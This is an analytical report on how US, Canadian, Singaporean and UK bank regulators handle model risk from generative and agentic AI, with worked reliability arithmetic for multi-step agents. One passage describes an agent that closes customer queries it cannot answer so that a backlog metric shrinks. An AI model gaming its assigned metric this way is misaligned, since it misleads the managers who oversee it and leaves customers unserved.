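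A bank now decides how closely to check a model based on its *materiality*, which combines the model's purpose with its exposure (how much business depends on it). *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a paper by the consultancy CRA, warns that banks will have to be able to defend these decisions, and that many will need to do a lot of work to quantify exposure.

The regulators also narrowed the definition of a model. It is now a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates". The word "complex" is new, and spreadsheet arithmetic and simple rule-based software no longer count as models. It is doubtful whether a program that drafts credit memos fits either the old definition or the new one. The regulators resolve that doubt in the footnote, where they call generative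 and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and exclude both from the guidance.

In the same footnote, the regulators tell banks to choose controls for anything the guidance leaves out based on their own risk management and governance practices. So a bank cannot ignore its memo writer. But this is weaker than the 2011 call for "a rigorous control process", because each bank now decides which controls are appropriate.

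The exclusion depends on the technology rather than the task. A contributor to the blog of FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, had written two posts on the assumption that the 2011 guidance covered generative AI. After April, the contributor concluded that the guidance no longer applied to, for example, a language model that sorts customers for identity checks. The new guidance would apply if a bank did the same sorting with a conventional statistical model. A bank that replaces the conventional model with a language model therefore moves its system outside the guidance, even though the system becomes harder to check.

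The regulators also set a common asset threshold for the first time, and they expect the guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The FDIC had used its own threshold of $1 billion since 2017. A smaller bank may still need the guidance if it has many complex models or does business well beyond ordinary community banking.

The regulators promised that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) promised only that non-compliance *alone* would not. According to another footnote in the guidance, supervisors can still act if a bank breaks the law, or if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices. An examiner who finds that a bank never validated a scorecard therefore has to show that this was unsafe, and cannot just point to the missing report. That could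 improve supervision, since missing reports are easy to find and sometimes unimportant. But it is hard to prove that a practice is unsafe before anyone has lost money.

### Examiners start asking questions

By June, despite the exclusion, examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking about AI during routine examinations. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which summarises a Reuters story with unnamed sources, reports that they mainly wanted to know whether an AI system could reach or infer data beyond its authorised limits, whether the bank could shut it down, and whether vendors and their subcontractors met the bank's own standards. They also asked about contingency plans for AI failures. Two months earlier, the regulators had dropped their explicit request for such plans from the guidance on vendor models.

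According to the Reuters story, the examiners only wanted to understand how banks were using AI. Several of their questions were about shutting a system down or carrying on without it. None of the reported questions was about how often a system is wrong or how the bank would find out, which is where a validator of credit scores would begin.

*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about advanced AI. The regulators were asking whether banks used models developed in China, used agents in cyber defence, and could control increasingly autonomous systems. These questions also concern security and control more than accuracy.

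State regulators now have an examination guide that covers the generative systems the federal guidance leaves out, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the association of state banking regulators, released the guide, called the AI Supervisory Framework, on 16 September. Its press release, carried by Targeted News Service, describes a resource for examining state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank firms. The framework contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, and state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

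The 79% is a share of the number of banks, not of their assets, and the OCC supervises JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Citibank, which have national charters. Most state-chartered banks are far smaller than $30 billion, so the states' guide covers many banks that the federal guidance largely does not, even for narrow models. In November, PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) described state regulators as making AI oversight part of routine supervision and setting clearer expectations for how banks should document their use of AI.

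### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework in Bulletin 2026-54, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super Intelligence" (SI) is the federal government's new name for AI. The OCC defines it as the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The bulletin cites Executive Order 14434, which appeared in the Federal Register on 2 October.

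The OCC's term "super intelligence" (SI) also covers narrow AI, such as a machine-learning credit score. The April guidance still applies to what the OCC calls "non-generative and non-agentic SI models", while the new framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems. The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI and reports that a human reviewed, edited and approved the text, a safeguard many banks also rely on for their credit memos.

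The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components into six pillars. The questions in the right-hand column illustrate how each pillar might apply to a program that drafts credit memos, and did not come from the OCC.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Possible question about a memo writer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | May it recommend a decision on the loan, or only summarise the file? |
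| Risk | The consequences if an output or action is unfit for its purpose | Could a missing covenant breach lead to a bad loan? |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions | Does an underwriter have to approve every draft? |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable for it | Which executive answers for the memos? |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep working | Could underwriters write next week's memos by hand? |
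| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Has anyone planted errors to see whether underwriters catch them? |

Under the risk pillar, the OCC suggests that banks rate a system by what could happen if it fails, how much agency the bank has given it, and how closely people oversee it, and less by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

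For some systems, this improves on the model guidance. Under the April definition, rule-based software with no statistical or financial theory behind it is not a model, so the simple agent in the example would escape review no matter how much money it could move. The Federal Reserve and its partners also treat complexity as raising a model's inherent risk, although they weigh it together with materiality. A bank that sorted its systems mainly by complexity would assign its best validators to the drafting tool.

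But if a system's rating depends partly on human oversight, the rating is only as reliable as that oversight. A memo-writing system would probably get a modest rating, because it takes no action and an underwriter checks each draft. If the underwriters start skimming, the risk rises but the rating stays the same. A bank may repeat its assessment after a material change, but it is unlikely to record a gradual loss of attention as one.

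In a benchmarking study described in WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls*, only one bank in five used tools to formally monitor how well its human reviewers of generative AI were working. Four of the six global systemically important banks that responded (banks whose failure could endanger the world's financial system) did so, using measures such as the number of errors reviewers detected. Two smaller challenger banks did too. If these were the only six banks that monitored their reviewers, the study had only about thirty respondents, and they were probably not all American. The figure is still the most relevant one available, and it suggests that most banks rely on human review without formally measuring how well it works.

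According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the OCC says in its section "Model Risk Management Extensions" that certain principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for developing, using, validating, governing and monitoring these systems. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of this work to the consequences of the use, how quickly the system changes, how much its output varies, and its reliance on outside or continuously updated models.

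Adapting the frequency makes sense for an AI memo writer, since the vendor may change the model several times a year. Adapting reviewers' independence is more worrying, because a bank could read the same passage as permission to let the team that wrote the prompt grade the memos, and that team has the least reason to look for faults. Morrison Foerster's summary also includes the good suggestion that monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance.

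The framework is not binding. Morrison Foerster stresses that it creates no new expectations or enforceable standards, and the OCC tells examiners not to treat SI as a separate category of risk. However, the 2011 guidance was also formally non-binding, and banks still spent heavily on complying with it. A sensible bank will therefore prepare for whatever the framework says examiners may consider.

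### A consultation that has not appeared

In April the three agencies also promised to ask for evidence. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that they planned to issue "in the near future" a request for information, a formal invitation to comment, about model risk management and in particular about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. In June PYMNTS could still point only to the plan, and so could CRA in July. The agencies do not appear to have issued the request by early December. (Searches tend to turn up an older one, on AI and machine learning, which the ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Seek Information on Banks' Use of AI, Machine Learning* (2021) reported in March of that year.)

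The regulators left out generative AI on the ground that it was new and changing quickly. Because it will keep changing quickly, they could give the same reason every year unless they hold a consultation or find some other way of deciding when they know enough.

### The argument over the exclusion

Patrick Harker, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia until 2025, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) that examiners need not wait for new rules, because they already have tools for making sure that AI systems operate safely. Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the FDIC, makes the practical case for reusing those tools inside banks. He says a bank that treats AI as a new category will need a new committee, a new policy and "eighteen months of consultants", while its existing programme already includes validation, monitoring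 and change control. He would put the riskiest AI systems through that programme, identify where it falls short, and document a compensating control for each gap.

Sharma, the model risk leader at Citi, defended the 2011 guidance before the regulators replaced it. In February, Sharma (2026) accepted that agents challenge its idea of a model as a fairly static representation, but called the guidance "one of the few stable reference points" for governing models. *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* describes a March paper in which he proposed that banks formally classify both a generative system and each application built on it as models, and validate them before deployment. Staff would also work from a library of approved prompts.

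The case for reusing existing model oversight is strongest for coverage, because the inventory, staff and approval process already exist and a bank can add a language model to its inventory in an afternoon. The case is weaker for detecting errors. The strains Meghji lists are variable output, models the bank did not train, and continuous vendor updates, and these are most of the problem when a bank uses a vendor's model to write memos. Documenting a compensating control does not solve that problem if the control is review by an underwriter whose accuracy nobody has measured.

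Most of the industry opposes validating generative AI, according to the Risk.net piece. Banks believed they had to keep up in adopting AI, and they saw validation as an obstacle. But Bank of America and Goldman Sachs did subject assistants such as Copilot to validation, and neither supporters nor opponents have produced figures on how long validation delays a system.

A stronger argument against the old framework than delay is that it can give false reassurance. A committee that sees a completed validation report tends to assume that somebody has tested the things that matter. If the validator back-tested the memo writer on borrowers whose collapse was already in its training data, the bank would have been safer with a warning and no back-test. Levitt and March's competency trap also supports removing the old expectations, because doing so gives validators a chance to develop new tests. It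 is unclear whether banks will pay for that development if nobody asks for it.

Some bankers also think that model validators are the wrong people to be in charge. WatersTechnology's *Banks split over AI risk management* describes a division between banks that treat AI as a model risk, managed by specialist teams, and banks that treat it as an enterprise risk, overseen by senior leaders. For now the model teams mostly have control. The examiners' questions in June support treating AI as an enterprise risk, since a validator of credit scores would have no special knowledge of subcontractors' security or of how to cut off a system's access to data. But a senior leader would be a poor judge of whether 200 test memos were enough. A bank needs both kinds of work, and if it treats AI as an enterprise risk, the testing may not get done.

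The remaining complaint is that the regulators have left a gap. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers now have to work out for themselves how to handle AI, especially agents. It cites a finding by Gallagher Re and MIT that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left significant gaps in cover. The percentage is less alarming than it looks, because hardly anyone used generative AI in 2021, so the starting figure must have been small, and the count is not limited to banks.

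Politicians have made the same complaint. In September, attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatened the financial system. According to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, they want Congress to take the opposite approach from the agencies that left agentic AI out of the guidance. In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the senator feared that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI. Canada, Singapore and the UK, by contrast, have kept AI inside model risk management.

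The federal government has still published AI resources for banks. In February the Treasury issued an AI Lexicon and a Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, the first two of six it plans (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026, *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks*). Together with the OCC's framework and the states' guide, these give banks plenty of advice. Another opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks should act even where regulators have said nothing.

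Banks' validators have mostly lost leverage. Suppose a validator finds that the memo writer omits covenant breaches, and the head of lending wants to launch it anyway. Under the 2011 guidance, the validator could argue that the memo writer was a model and that an examiner would expect the bank to fix it first, although the head of lending might have successfully disputed that it was a model. Now the validator can cite only the bank's own policy, which the bank can change. Effective challenge depends on the standing to force a change, and part of that standing came from outside the bank. Its loss would affect response more than coverage or detection, and would not show up in any inventory.

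### Banks that validate anyway

Risk.net counted two banks out of thirteen that validated generative AI by default. That probably understates how much validation there was, because banks that decided according to risk, such as Citi and JP Morgan, may also have validated some systems. The count was made before the regulators changed the guidance, so it doesn't show whether Bank of America and Goldman Sachs have continued validating, or how many other banks have stopped.

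Risk.net's comment piece gives banks a selfish reason to keep validating generative AI. In 2011 the supervisors waited for industry practice to mature before writing it down as guidance, and they may do so again. A bank that had dropped validation would then have to catch up. Cohen and Levinthal's idea of lockout suggests this could be hard, because a team that spent three years away from language models would have missed several generations of them.

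The same history could also lead to less strict oversight. If supervisors base their guidance on what most large banks do, they will call for validation according to risk rather than by default. The OCC's November framework already looks more like Citi's and JP Morgan's approach than Bank of America's and Goldman Sachs's.

Researchers can use the change to test an idea from Meyer and Rowan, who would expect ceremonial reviews to decline once regulators stop asking for them and reviews that catch real faults to survive. A researcher with access to one large bank's validation records for generative systems could compare the year before April 2026 with the year after, counting the faults that validators found and the ones that the bank fixed. If reviews fell by half and fixes stayed the same, the bank would have lost very little by doing fewer reviews.

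## Canada, Singapore and the UK keep AI inside model risk management

While US regulators were taking generative AI out of their model guidance, regulators in Canada, Singapore and the UK were extending their oversight of older models to cover it. Only the UK's principles were in force by December 2026. Canada's guideline takes effect in May 2027, and Singapore's in two stages, in October 2027 and October 2028. The evidence on whether covering generative AI this way works therefore comes almost entirely from the UK, and most of it is what firms have told their regulators.

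### Canada's broad definition

The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises Canada's banks and federally regulated insurers. Its 2017 guideline on models applied only to deposit-taking institutions and, according to the law firm DWW, only to models that produce quantitative estimates. The much wider version that OSFI released on 11 September 2025 also applies to insurers. The 2023 draft had included private pension plans, but OSFI left them out of the final text, according to another law firm, Torys (2025).

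OSFI's *Guideline E-23* defines a model as an application of assumptions or statistical techniques, including AI and machine learning, that "processes input data to generate results". A credit memo is a result, so BMO's Aura, which drafts commentary for credit submissions, would count as a model. Firms told OSFI that the definition was too broad. Munipalle replied in the letter accompanying the guideline that OSFI had left the definition broad on purpose.

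OSFI limits the work by letting banks sort their models by risk. A bank surveys its departments for models, including those from vendors, and decides whether each one carries more than negligible risk. If a model does, the bank records it in the inventory with its version, approved uses, known limitations and next review date. For other models, the bank needs to keep only basic facts such as the owner and the origin. A Canadian bank could therefore have a complete inventory and still exempt most of its generative systems from review. OSFI expects banks to approve and track these exemptions, so a supervisor could still find the exempted systems.

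Banks have to rate a model's *inherent* risk, its risk before any controls. OSFI does not want *residual* risk, which remains after controls, to determine how closely a bank oversees the model. This is stricter than the OCC's framework, because a Canadian bank should not give its memo-writing model a low rating merely because an underwriter checks every draft. However, OSFI lists a model's autonomy among the factors in its rating, so a bank could get around this by arguing that a system has little autonomy if a person approves everything it writes.

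After the rating, OSFI's expectations cover the model from design to retirement. For a system that writes memos, the owner would first set out what the system is for and what alternative controls it needs if nobody can explain how it works. A reviewer independent of the developers would test it before use, and again after a modification, a breach of its performance limits or a large change in its data. The bank would then monitor it for changes in performance and in anything it depends on, including version updates, and have a contingency plan in case it failed or became unavailable.

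Some of these expectations suit only models that banks build themselves. OSFI wants banks to document the origin of the data used to develop a model, but a bank cannot document what a vendor trained its language model on. OSFI also wants banks to keep a retired model for a while as a benchmark or fallback, which is impossible with a rented model once the vendor has switched it off. The guideline's main text discusses autonomous and self-learning models without mentioning generative AI, so banks will have to decide how to handle these gaps themselves.

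OSFI also lets a bank approve a model with known weaknesses if the bank adds compensating controls or if the people responsible for the model justify using it anyway. The second option is generous because, even if a validator finds that the memo writer omits covenant breaches, the head of lending can still launch it by justifying its use well enough.

### Singapore's review and its new guidelines

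Before it drafted any guidelines, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, carried out a thematic review of how banks managed the risks of AI models, including generative ones. The review took place in mid-2024. Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes information paper on AI model risk management* (2024), a law firm's summary, dates the resulting paper to 5 December 2024.

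The Singapore banks updated the policies of their existing risk departments and set up forums where several departments could discuss AI risks that no single department covered. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* also lists staff training. Meghji, the former FDIC official, warned that treating AI as a new category would mean a new committee and a new policy. The Singapore banks added a committee even though they kept their old policies, and MAS considered this good practice.

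MAS's *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024) covers how banks identified their AI, listed it in inventories and rated its importance. It spends about ten pages on development and seven on generative AI, but less than one on validation. Because MAS set out to describe good practices, the paper is more useful for learning what the more careful banks did than for judging how common weak practices were. It also describes a period when banks had far less experience with generative AI than they do now, and is mainly of historical interest.

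MAS used the review to write guidelines, which it proposed on 13 November 2025. It planned a twelve-month transition, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025). The industry body ASIFMA (2026) strongly supported the aim of promoting responsible AI while protecting customers and financial stability. MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that they apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, though firms may adapt them to their level of risk. Firms also remain accountable for AI that others build or run, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

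Singapore's 2024 paper was about AI model risk management, but the title of its guidelines refers only to AI risk management. The guidelines take the inventory, risk ratings and life cycle from model risk management and apply them to AI separately, so Singapore has not kept AI inside that discipline in quite the way Canada has.

The final timetable is longer than the one MAS proposed. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists 7 October 2027 as the start date for the expectations on oversight and risk management systems. Those on life cycle controls and firms' capabilities start a year later. The order makes sense because a bank has to know what systems it has before it can test them, but it means that for a year MAS will expect firms to oversee their AI systems without yet expecting all the controls that would help them detect faults. By October 2028, vendors will probably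 have retired many of the language models that firms use today.

Agentic AI will probably need further guidance. MAS intends to consult the industry in 2027 on what would be useful, according to Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026). Firms already have a handbook of practical advice on traditional, generative and agentic AI, which MAS published in March 2026 and a group of financial institutions helped to write, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026).

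### The UK's principles and what the regulator found

In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of banks and insurers, published Supervisory Statement 1/23 (SS1/23). It sets out five principles for managing model risk at banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. These banks should identify and classify their models, govern them from the board down, develop and use them carefully, validate them independently, and have ways to limit the damage when a model performs badly. The PRA's definition of a model includes those with qualitative outputs, so an AI tool that writes memos can count as one. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the principles took effect in May 2024 and that the PRA has added no rules specifically for AI.

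The PRA did have AI in mind. It and the Bank wrote to ministers in April 2026 that the principles apply to any technology but deliberately include factors relevant to AI, according to Financial Institutions News. They planned to build on them in 2026. On the same day, Sarah Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, rejected a parliamentary committee's criticism that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. (She is the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, not the Breeden who wrote about validating generative AI.)

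The PRA discussed AI under SS1/23 with 21 firms on 20 and 22 October 2025. PRA's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), the slides from those sessions, lists faults that its supervisors found. Some banks' inventories contradicted their own policies. For example, a policy might rate every AI model as at least medium in complexity while the inventory listed AI models as low. Some of the ratings that decide how much checking a model gets were wrong, even though a count of the entries would have shown good coverage.

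The PRA also worried about the standard tools for explaining a model, such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input variable contributed to a prediction. These tools assume that the variables are unrelated, which is rarely true in real data. For example, a borrower's income and savings tend to rise together. PRA researchers tested the tools on data where they knew how important each variable was. In one case, a tool ranked a variable second in importance when it was actually 35th. A validator who relied on that result could approve a model for the wrong reasons.

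The PRA thought banks monitored their AI models too rarely, and that six months between checks might be too long for a model that keeps recalibrating itself. It suggested having an approved fallback ready in case a model deteriorates suddenly and, in extreme cases, a kill switch. These suggestions are also good ones for an AI model that writes memos. The PRA also called deterioration a consequence of poor testing during development, which is less convincing because a model supplied by a vendor can also get worse when the vendor changes it.

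The slides never mention generative AI or language models. SHAP and LIME explain models that take a list of input variables, and the PRA's examples were all of that kind, from simple linear models to neural networks. Firms may well have raised language models in the discussion afterwards, but the advice the PRA prepared for them was about narrow models, although UK model risk management had formally covered all models for more than a year.

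### What firms reported in July 2026

The newest figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The survey was voluntary and closed on 31 July 2026, according to the law firm Burges Salmon (2026). The regulators published the results on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, including insurers and investment firms, and 105 completed the full questionnaire. Many of these firms are not banks, so the results do not reflect the effects of SS1/23 alone.

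Of the responding firms, 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024, although the regulators warned that the two groups of respondents differed. Generative AI made up 56% of the systems that firms reported. Foundation models, a roughly similar category, made up 17% in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Most of the AI that British firms now have to oversee is therefore of a kind they hardly used when the PRA wrote its principles.

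A growing share of it comes from outside. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, gives these figures for third-party systems and for how firms rated their systems:

| Share of reported AI systems | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party, among all systems | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party, among high-materiality systems | 35% | 53% |
| Rated high-materiality | 16% | 7% |

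In the last row, the share of systems rated high-materiality fell from 16% to 7%, but their number rose, so the total number of systems must have more than doubled. The number of firms in the survey rose by only two-thirds, from the 118 that Tech Monitor gives for 2024. So firms reported more systems each and rated most of the additions as less important. Those ratings may be correct, since operations and IT accounted for much more of the total than in 2024. But firms rate their own systems, and the PRA had already found inventories with ratings that were too low.

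Wraight reports that only 24% of respondents said they had deep knowledge of third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves, and that 81% relied on vendor assurances and contracts. The 77% may overstate firms' knowledge if they counted applications they had built around another company's language model. In 2024, when the regulators asked a broader question, 34% of firms said they completely understood the AI they used and 46% said they partly did.

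The survey also asked firms what they found difficult about governing AI, and they could choose more than one answer. The most common, chosen by 54%, was applying the principles of model risk management to vendors' models, and 49% chose overseeing systems that third parties provide or influence. Their country has kept AI inside model risk management, but about half of the firms have trouble applying it to third-party systems, which they know least about.

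DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms that completed the full survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring and about half reported periodic reviews. Meyer and Rowan would have predicted this gap, because a policy is easy to show to a regulator and monitoring costs money every month. Some firms may also have little need for monitoring, such as a small firm that uses AI only to summarise meetings. Almost half of all respondents had ten or fewer AI systems.

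The UK government's main response to dependence on vendors focuses on resilience. The Treasury designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties because a failure at one provider could disrupt thousands of firms, and regulators were due to start overseeing them on 13 July 2026. This oversight will not help a bank find out whether a vendor's model writes accurate memos, and Wraight notes that firms remain responsible for their own checks.

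### Whether inclusion works better

None of this shows that British banks catch more faults in their language models than American banks do. No regulator has published how many faults validators found, how many of those faults banks fixed, or the results of tests with deliberately planted errors. The survey relies on firms' reports about themselves and has no American counterpart with the same questions.

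Firms spoke well of the UK approach at three roundtables that the Bank of England held in late 2025 with smaller and UK-focused banks, global banks, and insurers. Several participants called SS1/23 pragmatic, and most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI (Bank of England, 2026). Firms have reason to be polite to their regulator, and to praise flexible principles if the alternative might be stricter rules. They had little reason to invent the complaints they made at the same meetings, so the complaints are probably more reliable evidence than the praise.

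Several participants said that traditional validation would not be sustainable as generative and agentic systems spread. Validators were used to understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, and this no longer worked for the most complex models. Participants wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring whole systems and on limiting what those systems can do. US bankers make much the same objection, but the British firms had concluded that validation should change and did not ask the PRA to exempt generative AI from it.

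Participants also said that cautious risk departments could delay AI projects. They disagreed about whether this caution was excessive, and the Bank's summary gives no figures for the length or cost of the delays. The summary suggests two possible causes: a shortage of staff who understand AI, and a wish to prove compliance comprehensively. Time that validators spend learning to test language models improves detection, whereas time spent filling in templates for the regulator probably improves it very little. Participants also blamed delays on data protection assessments and on vendors who did not know what regulated firms need in a contract.

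Including AI in model risk management could even reduce oversight of it, because a project team that expects validation to take months has a reason to describe its language model as a productivity tool, or not to mention it at all. The PRA found information missing from inventories. Heads of model risk from ten banks and building societies also reported gaps in inventories, validation and monitoring at a roundtable held by the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) in October 2025. Oliver Wyman sells advice on such problems, but its account agrees with the PRA's. It also describes the banks as still moving towards full compliance with SS1/23 seventeen months after the principles took effect. Neither account gives the number of missing systems or shows that anybody hid them deliberately.

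A bank could estimate what share of its AI systems the inventory covers by checking it against an independent list, for example one drawn from software invoices. If the invoices show 50 AI systems and 30 of them are in the inventory, the inventory covers roughly 60%. The true share is probably lower, because free tools don't appear on invoices and are also easier to leave off the inventory.

In October, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice at firms, drawn from its supervisory work and testing programmes. According to *Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026), the FCA found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. Supervisors' findings are better evidence than firms' own answers, but a collection of examples cannot show how common a problem is, or whether it would have been worse if the UK had left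 generative AI out of model risk management.

A study in Canada could help show whether including AI in model risk management works. Before E-23 takes effect in May 2027, a researcher could plant errors in the memos at a few Canadian banks, count how many the banks catch and correct, and repeat the exercise a year later. American banks of similar size could serve as a comparison. The largest banks would be poor subjects. Firms at the Bank's roundtables complained that different national rules raise their costs, and a bank that works in several countries may find it cheaper to follow the strictest rules everywhere. Its American validators would then keep testing language models because of OSFI or the PRA, and the comparison would show little difference even if inclusion works.

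## AI agents in banks: from validating an output to controlling actions

A credit memo has no effect until someone reads it, but an agent can change a record or send a payment before anyone checks its work. Validators therefore have to check what an agent can access as well as how accurate it is. The people who control that access mostly work outside model validation.

### What changes when a model can act

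Suppose the bank connects its memo-writing model to the loan system and an email account so that it can request missing documents and update borrowers' files. The validator tests this agent on old cases and finds it accurate. A month later, the technology department gives the agent's account permission to release loan funds. The model, prompt and test scores have not changed, but a mistake that used to put a wrong date in a file can now send money to the wrong person.

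An agent's behaviour also depends on its tools. If an address-lookup service starts returning results in a new format, the agent may misread them. An agent that keeps notes on earlier cases may handle its hundredth borrower differently from its first, and a test that starts with an empty memory won't reveal this. An agent may also rely on the output of another agent that a different team maintains. Even a simple agent with five possible actions at each of ten steps can follow nearly ten million sequences, and the validator can try only a few of them.

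Sharma (2026), in *SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI*, argues that the 2011 validation methods suit models that stay stable between reviews, and may miss a system whose behaviour changes without formal redevelopment. This concern applies more to agents than to a memo-writing tool rented from a vendor, because an agent can change without any action by the vendor, for example when it accumulates notes or the bank extends its permissions.

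An agent can do harm without malfunctioning. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that an agent's unexpected actions in pursuit of its assigned goal can create weaknesses that are hard to spot at the time, and that the problems can compound as the agent continues. For example, an agent told to clear a backlog of customer queries might close the ones it can't answer. The backlog would shrink, so a manager who tracked only its size would think the agent was working well.

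### Fifty steps at 99%

Long tasks also give an agent many chances to go wrong. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, and the agent never recovers from an error, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. For 50 steps at 99% reliability:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

At 99% reliability per step, the agent fails about four tasks in ten. To complete 95% of its tasks, it would need to be about 99.9% reliable per step, which means a tenth as many errors.

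Real agents don't meet either assumption. Their errors are unlikely to be independent, because one badly scanned file can spoil many steps of the same task. Suppose nine tasks in ten are easy, and the agent gets 99.9% of their steps right, while the tenth is hard, and it gets about 91% right. The average is still 99% per step, but about 86% of tasks succeed, because most errors fall in the hard ones. In the extreme case, where all the steps of a task succeed or fail together, 99% of tasks succeed. Such correlation makes the 60% figure too pessimistic. It can also make failures harder to absorb, since an agent with the same average could work for a month without errors and then, by misreading one rule, get every payment wrong for a day.

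Agents can also notice a failed step and try again. If an agent repairs 80% of its errors, 0.2% of steps leave a lasting one, and the success rate for 50 steps rises to about 90%. But if its checks also introduce an error into one correct step in every 200, the rate drops to about 71%. Correlated errors make self-checking less effective, because an agent that misunderstood the task will probably misunderstand it again when it checks its work. In Garcia-Lorite and Merino's lending test, telling the model to review its ratio sometimes made the answers worse.

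These rates are illustrative. A "step" has no fixed size and could be one click or a whole customer enquiry, so a vendor's claim of 99% reliability per step means little unless the vendor says what it counts as a step.

The agent also has to repair an error in time, and it usually can't repair a payment that has already left the bank. Suppose a reviewer checks each case just before the final step, which is a payment. Out of 1,000 tasks at the original 60% success rate, about 395 go wrong. If the reviewer catches 90% of these, around 355 go back for more work and 40 wrong payments go out. The review reduces the harm from errors by about 90% without making the agent more reliable.

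### What the agents do and who watches them

By June 2026, 51% of banks were piloting agents, according to a KPMG survey cited in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026). The banks give these agents very different amounts of power.

BNY, a US bank that holds assets and processes payments for other financial institutions, had nearly 140 "digital employees" in May, according to Microsoft's *Banking on change* (2026). Microsoft supplies BNY with AI tools, so it has a reason to present them favourably. Each digital employee has a login, an employee number and a human supervisor. One corrects faulty addresses on international payments. It uses a mapping service to work out whether "York" is in Britain, South Africa or Australia, checks the country code against anti-money-laundering requirements, and submits the corrected payment for a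 person to review. Another drafts replies to clients who ask why a transfer hasn't settled, and a manager reviews each draft.

BNY divides oversight of its AI agents between departments. A proposed agent passes through sixteen steps, including review boards, compliance gates and model risk evaluations, before operations managers begin supervising it. Picker and Shah (2026), in *Digital Employees, AI Bootcamps*, reported in February that Rachel Lewis, then head of payment operations, oversaw nine digital employees along with thousands of people. The managers' dashboard shows work volume, cycle times, missed transactions and how often reviewers approve the output. Model validators thus evaluate an agent before launch, but most of the evidence about its later performance goes to operations.

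Microsoft reports that checks that once took five or six minutes now take less than 30 seconds, and that open payment investigations fell by nearly 80%. These are large gains in speed, but neither figure measures how often the checks are wrong. If the 30 seconds includes the human review, the reviewer can't be checking much.

The case study also mentions that reviewers sent back some of the payment agent's responses. The team concluded that the responses were right and the reviewers were following old habits, so it responded with coaching and retraining. The team may well have been right, but the dashboard would have shown the same pattern if the reviewers had found real faults, and Microsoft doesn't describe how the team ruled this out. A bank that relies on human review should be slow to dismiss its reviewers' objections.

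UBS's agents go further and can carry out trades and money transfers once a financial adviser approves the transaction. Morgan Stanley told Reuters in July that its agents would have no autonomy over portfolio decisions. At both banks, much of the daily oversight falls to people whose main job is advising clients.

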